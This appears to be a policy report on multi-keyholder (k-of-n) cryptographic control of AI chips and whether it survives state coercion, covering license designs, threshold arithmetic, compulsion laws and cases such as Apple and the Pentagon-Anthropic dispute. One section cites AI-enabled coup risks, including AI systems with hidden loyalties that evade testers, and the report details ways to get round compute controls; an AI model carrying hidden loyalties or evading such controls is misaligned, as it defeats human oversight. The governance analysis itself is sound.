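# Whether Multi-Keyholder Control of AI Compute Survives State Coercion and Seizure

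## How several keyholders can control AI compute

AI compute means the specialized chips, and the data centers that house them, that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Under multi-keyholder control, a proposal for governing this compute, several people or organizations would each hold a cryptographic key, and a large cluster of chips would run at full capacity only while enough of them approved. This rule is called k-of-n authorization, meaning that at least k of the n keyholders must approve. For example, a company, a regulator, and an auditor or foreign government might each hold a key, so that none of them could use the cluster alone.

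Such a scheme is hard to enforce against a state. A government has police and courts, often has the data center on its own territory, and may decide to take the machines without the keyholders' signatures. How much protection the keys then provide depends partly on cryptography and much more on who holds them and what the government is willing to do. Nobody has publicly placed a frontier cluster, one big enough to train the most capable models, under this kind of control, so most of the evidence comes from other fields in which states have faced locks, vetoes and shared keys.

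### Why control the chips, and why share the control

People who want to restrain AI development can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are all easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are also physical objects that a seller or government can withhold, and very few firms can make them. Inspectors can count units of computing power.

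Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between six and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips.

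Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But when the research group Epoch AI searched for large data centers, it located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. The approach also assumes that dangerous models need large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that distributed training, which spreads one job across many small sites, could invalidate that assumption. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, though models of that size are far below the frontier.

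The case for sharing control comes from a fear of what a small group could do without having to share. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set it out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They name three risk factors for a coup:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so stop needing human supporters.
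- Someone inside an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Shared keys help prevent exclusive access, because a head of government who needs five signatures to run a cluster cannot use it alone. They do much less to prevent secret loyalties, since a keyholder can approve a training run in good faith without knowing what loyalties it will instill. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing capabilities with several independent stakeholders, which is a looser arrangement than a lock on the hardware. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while gaining power, but it counts technically enforced terms of service among those that nobody can remove unilaterally. Multi-keyholder control assumes that this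 is also true of locks on chips.

### One approval, from request to expiry

Published designs cover the steps in pieces. Put together, an approval under a 5-of-9 rule would run roughly as follows.

A company that wants to train a model sends the nine keyholders a request stating how much computation it wants to use, on which chips, and for what purpose. The keyholders need to know enough about the job to judge it, but Sastry and colleagues point out that some of the details may be commercially sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company prove a fact about the planned run without disclosing the information behind it.

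Each keyholder then signs or declines. A keyholder creates a digital signature with a private key that they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The system then checks whether at least k of the n keyholders have approved. The simplest method is to collect separate signatures and count them. The keyholders could instead use a threshold signature, for which the signing key exists only as n shares. Any k holders can jointly produce one valid signature, but fewer than k cannot. *FedPoP* (2025), a paper on collaborative machine learning, describes a version in which whoever checks the signature cannot tell which members took part. If a state pressured the keyholders, the approval would not show officials who had refused, but it also would not show the public who had given in.

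A license is a small file that becomes valid once enough keyholders have signed it. The example in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, names one chip and carries a serial number so that the chip can reject a license it has already used. It permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, or six to eight days of work at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its firmware, adds the allowance to a meter, and counts down as it computes. In Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip do this check instead. Each circuit first generates a nonce, a random number used for one request, and accepts only a license made for that number.

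When a chip's license runs out, the chip halts until it receives another. It could instead slow down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for reduced capacity after expiry, and one scheme that Ansari describes would leave a chip with 1% of its performance.

Short licenses let keyholders stop a misbehaving user sooner, but they also make honest users more vulnerable to network failures, so the 2025 design favors licenses that last several days. Owners might also save licenses instead of using them, which would keep the chips running after the keyholders stopped signing. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators demand proof of use before they issue more. A state that takes over a cluster could use what remains of the current license, and any saved ones, without the keyholders' approval.

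### Starting, stopping and lapsing

Keyholders in such a scheme can authorize the chips to run, but they can't switch them off directly. To stop the chips, enough keyholders must refuse to sign the next license that fewer than k, the number of signatures required, are willing to sign.

Other proposals give keyholders the power to shut compute off. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a plan for several countries to build artificial general intelligence together, would give the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centers. A kill switch lets its holder interrupt a run, but by itself gives no say in whether the run starts.

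An off switch that works by sending a message is also weak against whoever holds the site. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can therefore block a stop signal. They conclude that a license that expires is the only reliable remote off switch. If chips stop when their license expires, a coercive state has to get k keyholders to approve every renewal, whereas if chips run until someone objects, the state only has to block the objection, and unplugging a cable may be enough.

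Some designs would restrict chips that lack current signatures without disabling them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose blocking a chip unless its owner installs, about every three months, a firmware update signed by k of n parties. But they would also let chips fall back on a permanent set of baseline rules, for example one that only caps cluster size. The fallback protects owners against keyholders who abuse their position. It also lets a state that has the chips but no signatures keep using them within the baseline rules, and looser rules let it do more. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a baseline would make states more willing to accept a k-of-n vote they could lose, but doubt it would satisfy major powers if it shut them out of frontier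 research indefinitely.

### The proposals, and what exists today

Fairly little has been written about multiparty control. Sastry and colleagues describe it as a way to split the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, or to give it to a third party that governs them all. Participants would use digital votes and vetoes to decide how to use large amounts of compute. Chips would begin processing only once every party had signed the workload, so k equals n. In a domestic version, government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the rights.

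Sastry and colleagues cite as precedent the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until authorized people release it. The comparison is a weak guide to state coercion because a permissive action link protects a government's weapon from people who lack the government's permission, whereas AI keyholders might have to resist the government itself. Sastry and colleagues also worry that every party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress, and that arrangements with many vetoes have a record of blocking the goals they were meant to serve. They call the proposal speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

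Belfield, who co-wrote that paper, proposes a narrower use for multiparty control. It appears in the third phase of his Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips that would bar imports by states without certified AI regulation. The chips for a frontier run would start only after all parties had approved the workload, which he likens to distributing a veto. The purpose is to make a diverted chip useless to whoever diverts it, but a smuggler is a much weaker opponent than a member government that turns on its fellow keyholders.

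Both proposals require unanimity, but other designs are more flexible. Petrie and colleagues would accept licenses signed by all or a majority of a set of governments, and the 2024 firmware design mentions a threshold of two thirds of approved regulators.

None of this is in use. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative, and rates multiparty control of training runs as speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys, how to manage them, or what happens when a signatory does not respond. Off switches built into chips still need research and development, as do licenses that could withstand a state with physical access. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the hardware would take another four years to become widespread.

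Only blunter tools work today. Cloud companies cut off customers, governments restrict chip exports, and inspectors can visit data centers. A cutoff or an export ban leaves the decision with one company or one government, whereas shared keys would divide it among several keyholders.

Several of the technologies needed for multi-keyholder control already exist. Threshold signing is widely used on blockchains, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so the cryptography for sharing keys is mature. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, which refuses firmware without a valid signature. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported that they were working on a proof of concept for their secure processor. It uses off-the-shelf parts, costs less than $5,000 a unit and is not intended to meet their full security requirements. No one has yet combined these technologies into a cluster that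 only a group of independent keyholders can control. Some proposed international AI agreements would need something like it. Of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would require an authority's approval before training and three include firmware licenses.

### Counting the keys in a state's reach

How exposed a scheme is to one state depends first on a count. Call the state's reach, r, the number of keyholders that it can compel, threaten or replace. It can authorize a workload alone if

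r ≥ k.

It can also refuse. If all r of its keyholders decline, n−r remain, and they can still approve as long as n−r is at least k. The state therefore has blocking power, meaning enough keys to prevent any approval, if

r ≥ n−k+1.

If any k of n keyholders can sign, blocking a signature takes n−k+1 refusals, because after only n−k refusals the remaining k keyholders can still sign. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n−k, which is one too few.

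Suppose there are nine keyholders and one state can reach four of them. Under a 5-of-9 rule, it needs five keys to authorize use of the cluster and five to block it, so it can do neither. Under a 7-of-9 rule, it needs seven keys to authorize use but only three to block it, so it still cannot run the cluster alone but can stop the others from running it.

| Rule | Keys needed to authorize | Keys needed to block | A state with 4 keys in reach |
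|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-9 | 3 | 7 | can authorize, cannot block |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | can do neither |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | can block, cannot authorize |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | can block, cannot authorize |

If starting the chips takes k of n keys, a state must control k keyholders to start them and n−k+1 to stop them. These two numbers always add up to n+1, which is ten for nine keyholders, so requiring one more key to start the chips means the state needs one fewer to stop them. With a simple majority threshold of five, a state that controls up to four of the nine keyholders can do neither. If it controls five, no choice of k denies it both powers, and the designers can only choose which one to let it have.

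Requiring every keyholder's approval seems the safest way to prevent misuse by one government, since that government would need every key. But it also lets any single keyholder shut the cluster down, and a state can use that veto to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe approvers who refuse to renew a whole system's license to gain leverage. In their worst case, a state secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips, then refuses to sign for everyone else's. If a license from any one government is enough, however, the chips stop only when all the governments refuse.

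The count treats each key as either within the state's reach or outside it, but a keyholder may resist for a week and then give in. It also assumes that keyholders outside the state's reach will judge a request on its merits. The value of r depends on what the state is prepared to do.

A state with fewer than k keys can start by raising r. It can compel keyholders by law or, where the law falls short, pressure them personally through threats, detention or commercial punishment. It can change the rules so that its own appointees hold the keys or the operator must by law lower the threshold, though a statute cannot change public keys that a manufacturer has hardwired into the chips. It can seize the company or the site, which gives it the hardware and any allowance left on the meters but no signatures. Once it has the chips, it can try to defeat the locks, and if that works, k no longer matters.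 Or it can leave the governed cluster switched off and build another with chips that need nobody's approval.

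## Laws that let a state compel keyholders to cooperate

A government that lacks enough signatures can make three demands. It can order a keyholder to sign a particular request, which produces one license and leaves the key with its holder. It can demand the key itself, which would let officials sign anything they liked for as long as the chips accepted that key. Or it can order someone to build a bypass, such as firmware that skips the license check. That order would more likely go to the chip designer or the cluster's operator than to a keyholder.

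Legislatures wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as filling military orders or reading suspects' messages. No court has applied any of them to someone who holds a key to AI compute, so lawyers can only argue from the statutes and from disputes about phones, email and AI models.

These laws matter most for private keyholders. A head of government can instruct an agency that holds a key, but needs legal authority to compel an auditor, a company or a university. Suppose that under a 5-of-9 rule two keyholders are American federal agencies, three are private American organizations, and four are abroad. If the agencies obey and the private organizations are free to refuse, the US government can count on only two keys. If it can lawfully compel all three private organizations, it has the five keys it needs to run the cluster without the foreign keyholders.

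### The Defense Production Act

The strongest candidate in US law for compelling keyholders is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry would supply the military. Its main power to compel is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed how far the Act would go in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026).

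Section 4511(a) lets the president do three things:

- put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely, including for software;
- make anyone capable of performing a contract accept and perform it;
- allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks national defense needs.

Officials used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites.

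A priority order would move the government's request to the front of a keyholder's queue, but the keyholder could still refuse it. An allocation order to the operator could reserve all of the cluster's capacity for the government, but the operator couldn't deliver it without signatures from k keyholders. To get those signatures, the government would have to compel the keyholders by treating a signature as a service that it can order or allocate.

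Whether it could do so depends largely on Rozenshtein's distinction between existing products and new ones. He considers two demands the Pentagon might make of Anthropic. The first is to supply its model, Claude, without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. The second demand is to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. That looks much more like ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorize.

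An order to sign resembles the demand for Claude on different terms. The keyholder already produces signatures with the same key and software, and the government would say it wants one more. The keyholder would reply that it supplies a review that can end in refusal, and that it offers nobody guaranteed approval. If Rozenshtein is right about the allocation power, the keyholder's case is reasonable but perhaps weaker than the government's. The government would have a weaker case for ordering firmware that ignores the license check than for ordering a signature, because writing that firmware is closer to retraining. Its case for demanding the key would also be weaker, because keyholders don't supply keys as a business.

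Federal regulations also give keyholders some protection. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A keyholder could therefore publish terms saying that it signs only requests that have passed a review. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and the keyholder would then have to rely on the statute. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the statute more broadly. Courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, which helps Baker's argument.

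The president may also have to make two findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I requires findings that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute itself ties those findings to control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an order to one keyholder might not need them.

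A keyholder might also invoke the First Amendment. Rozenshtein raises this possibility for forced retraining, which might make a company express values it rejects. A keyholder that signs a license declares its approval, so forcing it to sign arguably makes it affirm something it doesn't believe. The government would answer that signing is a functional act, like unlocking a door. The courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects against forced retraining or forced signing.

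Even a keyholder with a good case might lose most of what it was protecting. Because the Act carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can arrive within days. A company that has shipped goods under protest may later recover money, but a keyholder cannot take back its signature, and the chips will run until the license expires. If each license lasts about a week, the court might stop the next approval, but it would probably be too late if one license covers a whole training run.

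The Act also weakens contracts between keyholders. Under section 4557, a person who complies with an order is not liable for the resulting damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A contract that makes a keyholder pay the others for an improper signature would therefore do little to deter a keyholder from signing under such an order.

The Act is still in force, but most of it may expire on December 11, 2026. The previous expiry date was September 30, but Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, postponed it, as the Congressional Record (2026) shows. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress has been renewing the Act for short periods. A November 2025 law extended it from September 30 of that year to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's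 *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so most of the Act's powers had lapsed for several weeks before the law passed. The report's 2026 update records a further extension in December 2025. Section 4557, the shield against damages, does not expire.

A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. It would also limit the priority power to national emergencies or natural disasters that the president has declared, and to public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The limit would constrain a president less than it appears to, because the president declares the national emergency. Recent use of the Act has mostly involved money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes payments for a gas pipeline and power lines.

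### Court orders and Apple's signing key

American courts can also compel assistance under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets them issue orders in support of their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

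In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the same Act to order Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The order required Apple to write a version of its operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. Apple would also have had to sign this version, because an iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature. In a filing that March, prosecutors said the FBI could do the work itself if Apple handed over its source code and private signing key. They wrote that they had not asked for these because they expected Apple to find that less palatable. The government therefore had all three demands available in one case, and chose between them partly by how much resistance it expected.

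The California case never produced a ruling on appeal, because the FBI found another way into the phone and the government dropped its request. That same February, another magistrate judge refused a similar order in a New York drug case. According to Rozenshtein, the judge concluded that the government was seeking authority Congress had chosen not to give it. The government later got into that phone too.

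The All Writs Act is poorly suited to compelling keyholders to help run a cluster. It fills gaps in powers that a court already has, so an order under it must support something else, usually a search warrant. When a government wants a keyholder's signature so that it can train a model, it has no warrant for the order to support. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly grants a power to compel.

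Courts have gone further when an investigation required the key itself. In 2013 the FBI was investigating a user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a federal court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected every customer's traffic. Levison first supplied it on paper, in tiny type that was almost impossible to use. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so within days, then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, largely because Levison had not raised his main objections in time. Investigators wanted Lavabit's key to read messages, whereas a license key reveals nothing about anyone. A court could distinguish the two on that ground, but a keyholder could not safely assume that it would.

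### Access to finished models

A state could also get around the keyholders by letting them approve a training run and then compelling the developer to share the resulting model. S.5061, a bill that Senator Mark Warner announced in July 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain frontier models at least 21 days before release. Developers would have to provide each model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software needed to run it. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that developers would be fined at least $100,000 a day for releasing a model without giving the required access. The attorney general would first have to give notice and allow seven days to comply.

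The bill's purpose is security testing. It would not make anyone sign a license or build a backdoor into a chip, and the government could not use it to block a release. But a law of this kind would give a government a model that the keyholders had approved for someone else's use. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so officials who kept a copy might need no governed compute. Designers could encrypt the weights so that only governed chips could load them, but that would conflict with a duty to supply everything needed to run the model. King & Spalding thinks Congress is unlikely to pass the bill in its current form before the session ends.

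### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

The most public recent dispute over an order to build in access for the authorities began in Britain. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to maintain the ability to help with later warrants. That can include the ability to remove encryption the operator applied. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice.

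The Home Secretary reportedly served a technical capability notice on Apple in January 2025. The *Washington Post* first reported the notice on February 7 and said Britain wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, summarizes the reports and notes that neither side had confirmed them.

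The notice reportedly concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data, including backups, with keys held only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read it. Two weeks after the *Post*'s story, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and announced that existing users there would have to turn it off. Apple did not build the access the government reportedly wanted. Without the feature, though, Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and can hand over the backups in response to a warrant. The British government therefore gained access to the backups of British users who would otherwise have used the feature, although its reported demand had gone well beyond Britain.

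Apple also went to the tribunal. The government asked the judges to keep secret even the bare details of the case, meaning its existence, its substance and the names of the parties. At one point it asked them not to list the March hearing publicly. The judges refused this, calling an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step", and on April 7 they rejected the wider request too. Under the judgment, courts should usually accept a minister's assessment of a risk to national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Apple won on publicity under that standard, which would also apply to a keyholder who disputed the need for a training run.

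American officials also objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that a back door would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy, and President Trump said he had told the British they could not do this. That August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The following month, the Home Office reportedly issued a second, narrower notice that covered only British users' data. Apple's case over the original notice was dismissed, and in August 2026 the press reported Apple had brought a new challenge.

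Apple's dispute suggests that a large company can resist for well over a year, particularly with a powerful foreign government on its side. Most keyholders would have neither advantage. Apple could answer the first notice by withdrawing a feature in one country. A keyholder has no equivalent option, because withdrawing from the scheme amounts to refusing to sign.

British law does not fit keyholders very well. A technical capability notice supports surveillance powers such as interception, and approving a training run is not surveillance. An older statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets authorities demand keys to encrypted information, with up to two years in prison for refusal, or five in national security cases. But section 49(9) exempts a key that its owner intends only for electronic signatures and has never used for anything else. A license-signing key would qualify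 if the keyholder used it only to sign licenses. Designers could meet this condition with almost no extra work, since good security practice already favors a separate key for each purpose.

### Australia and China

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 distinguishes more explicitly between orders to help using abilities a company already has, called technical assistance notices, and orders to develop a new ability to help, called technical capability notices. The Act applies to a long list of "designated communications providers", including companies that offer an electronic service to even one user in Australia. A keyholder that issued licenses over the internet to a cluster with Australian customers could arguably qualify.

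The Act covers help such as removing electronic protection that the provider applied and assisting access to a data processing device. An assistance notice could require a keyholder to sign, because the keyholder already has everything it needs to do so. The notice would still have to serve a purpose that the Act recognizes, such as national security or enforcing laws against serious crime.

The Act also bars any notice that would require a provider to build a systemic weakness, which it defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. Firmware that disabled license checks on every chip of a given model would probably qualify, but a weakness confined to one target's equipment might not. The limit would protect keyholders less than it would protect the locks, because a single compelled signature creates no weakness in the lock. The chip receives a valid license and works as its designers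 intended.

China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in 2017, is far less specific. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on them for necessary help. Translators render the verb as either "request" or "require", but Article 7 makes cooperation a duty in either case.

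These articles do not distinguish between using an ability and building one, as Australian law does, or exempt signature keys, as British law does. An agency could plausibly invoke them to demand a signature, the key itself or new firmware. The main limit in the text is that the work must be intelligence work done in accordance with law. A training run for a spy agency would meet that condition more easily than one for an industrial ministry, but the law provides no independent judge to decide what qualifies. Anyone counting the keyholders that the Chinese state could compel should probably include every private keyholder inside China, and should hesitate to exclude a Chinese citizen or company abroad, since Article 7 states no territorial limit.

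### Penalties, secrecy and appeal

The laws also differ in how they treat someone who refuses, and in whether anyone else finds out.

| Law | Who issues the order | Penalty | Secrecy | Challenge | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (US) | The president or delegated officials | For willful refusal, up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | No general gag | Federal courts | Mainly people and companies in the US |
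| All Writs Act (US) | A federal court | Contempt of court | The court can seal the case | Ordinary appeal | Anyone under the court's jurisdiction |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | A court order to comply, then contempt | Recipient may not reveal it without permission | Review by the minister; the tribunal | Can go to operators abroad |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Agency heads for existing abilities; the attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, for new ones | About A$10 million for a company when the Act passed | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Limited judicial review | Covers foreign providers, with a defense if compliance abroad would break local law |
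| National Intelligence Law (China) | Intelligence agencies | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Complaints to the authorities; no court appeal in the law itself | No stated limit |

A $10,000 fine would not trouble a large company, but a year in prison would matter a great deal to the employee who holds its key. Designers who want keyholders to resist coercion may therefore do better to split each keyholder's signing power among several people, none of whom can sign alone. A state can still order the organization to make its staff sign, but it could not get the signature by frightening one employee.

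Secret orders can keep keyholders from checking one another. A government could serve k of them separately, and each might believe the others had approved voluntarily. The cluster would then run on licenses that looked proper. Keyholders could reduce this risk by publishing every request and signature, so that outsiders could at least notice unusual patterns and ask about them. Threshold signatures that conceal who took part, like those in *FedPoP*, would make such patterns harder to see. A gag order could also stop a keyholder from explaining why it had signed, though British and Australian recipients may consult a lawyer.

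### Keyholders who cannot comply

Designers can make it technically impossible for keyholders to comply with some of these laws. A keyholder can generate its key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key but never reveals it. If the keyholder has no way to extract the key, it cannot comply with a court order to disclose it. The government might still seize the device, so physical security also matters.

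The same approach does not work against an order to sign. Apple could make itself unable to read customers' backups because the service worked without that ability. The multi-keyholder scheme needs keyholders who can sign, and any keyholder able to approve a legitimate request is also able to approve an illegitimate one.

Designers could still limit what a keyholder can sign, and how quickly. A signing device might publish each request, then wait two weeks before releasing a signature. That would give the keyholder time to reach a court and the other keyholders time to object. Honest users would have to apply earlier, which seems tolerable for training runs that take months to plan. A device could also reject requests above a fixed size, although a government might then split its work into smaller requests. Both measures work only if the keyholder cannot change the device's settings, because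 otherwise the government can order the keyholder to change them.

Keyholders' most drastic option is to destroy their keys. Under a 5-of-9 rule, destroying five keys would permanently stop the cluster from running under its existing locks. If fewer were destroyed, the chips could still run, but the government would need a larger share of the remaining keys. A keyholder who destroyed a key after receiving an order would risk punishment for contempt or obstruction. One who had set the device in advance to erase the key after an unusual request might have a better defense, but any false alarm would bring the cluster closer to a permanent shutdown.

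None of these measures would stop a legislature from banning the arrangement. It could forbid companies to operate clusters that need outsiders' approval, or require them to keep a way of running the chips without that approval. When Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain, new users there similarly lost the option of a system that Apple could not open. But a ban would not unlock chips with hardwired public keys. Unless someone defeated the locks, the owner would have to keep obtaining signatures or replace the chips.

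## Threats, detention and commercial punishment of keyholders

A government that has no law to compel a keyholder, or doesn't want to wait for a court, can try to force cooperation through threats or punishment. Officials might threaten the keyholder or a relative with prison, arrest an organization's local staff, cancel its contracts, or tell its customers to stop dealing with it. The chips can't prevent this because a signature made under threat is identical to one made willingly.

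Officials who want an approval need the keyholder to be able to sign. A detained keyholder without a signing device cannot provide any of the k required signatures, so detention works mostly as a threat, or as a way to frighten colleagues who still have access to the key.

### Threats against local staff

In September 2021, the team of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, used a phone app to tell voters which candidate in each district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Apple and Google had kept the app up despite demands from Russian officials to remove it, but both removed it on September 17, the first of three days of voting in a parliamentary election.

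The *Washington Post* reported in March 2022 that agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, where she checked in under an assumed name. The agents came to her room and told her time was running out, and within hours nobody could download the app. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

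Both companies had withstood legal demands but gave in when officials threatened individuals. Their headquarters were in California, outside Russia's reach, but they had employees in Moscow to protect. A count of the keyholders that a state can pressure should therefore include foreign organizations with staff in the country. Voters needed the app that weekend, so the companies could not undo the concession afterward, just as a keyholder cannot take back a signature.

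A Brazilian case ended differently. In March 2016, police in São Paulo arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not given a court messages it wanted for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it could not hand over information it did not have. An appeals judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day. Because WhatsApp could not read the messages, arresting Dzodan could not produce them, but he was jailed anyway. Keyholders are in a weaker position than WhatsApp because everyone knows they can sign.

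### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The best-documented recent test of a company's willingness to refuse a government demand is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic held no key, but its terms for military users barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

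The department had worked with Anthropic under such restrictions for about two years, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

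On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's affiliates and other agencies. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

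Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called the company hostile in a memorandum, wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here," and sent him new contract language.

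The government's main argument was that a private supplier should have no say in military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Michael's memorandum described Claude as a black box that a hostile company could disable or alter during a war. He later said that Anthropic had told the department in December that it would have to call for permission, in real time, for an exception to either of the two restrictions. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that the government could not trust Anthropic and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by WFMD, also said it had no interest in the forbidden uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

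The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. That is a reasonable concern for a military, and it also applies to every scheme in which outsiders must approve a government's use of compute.

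### One designation struck down, the other upheld

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Lin heard the challenge to the broader measures and to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

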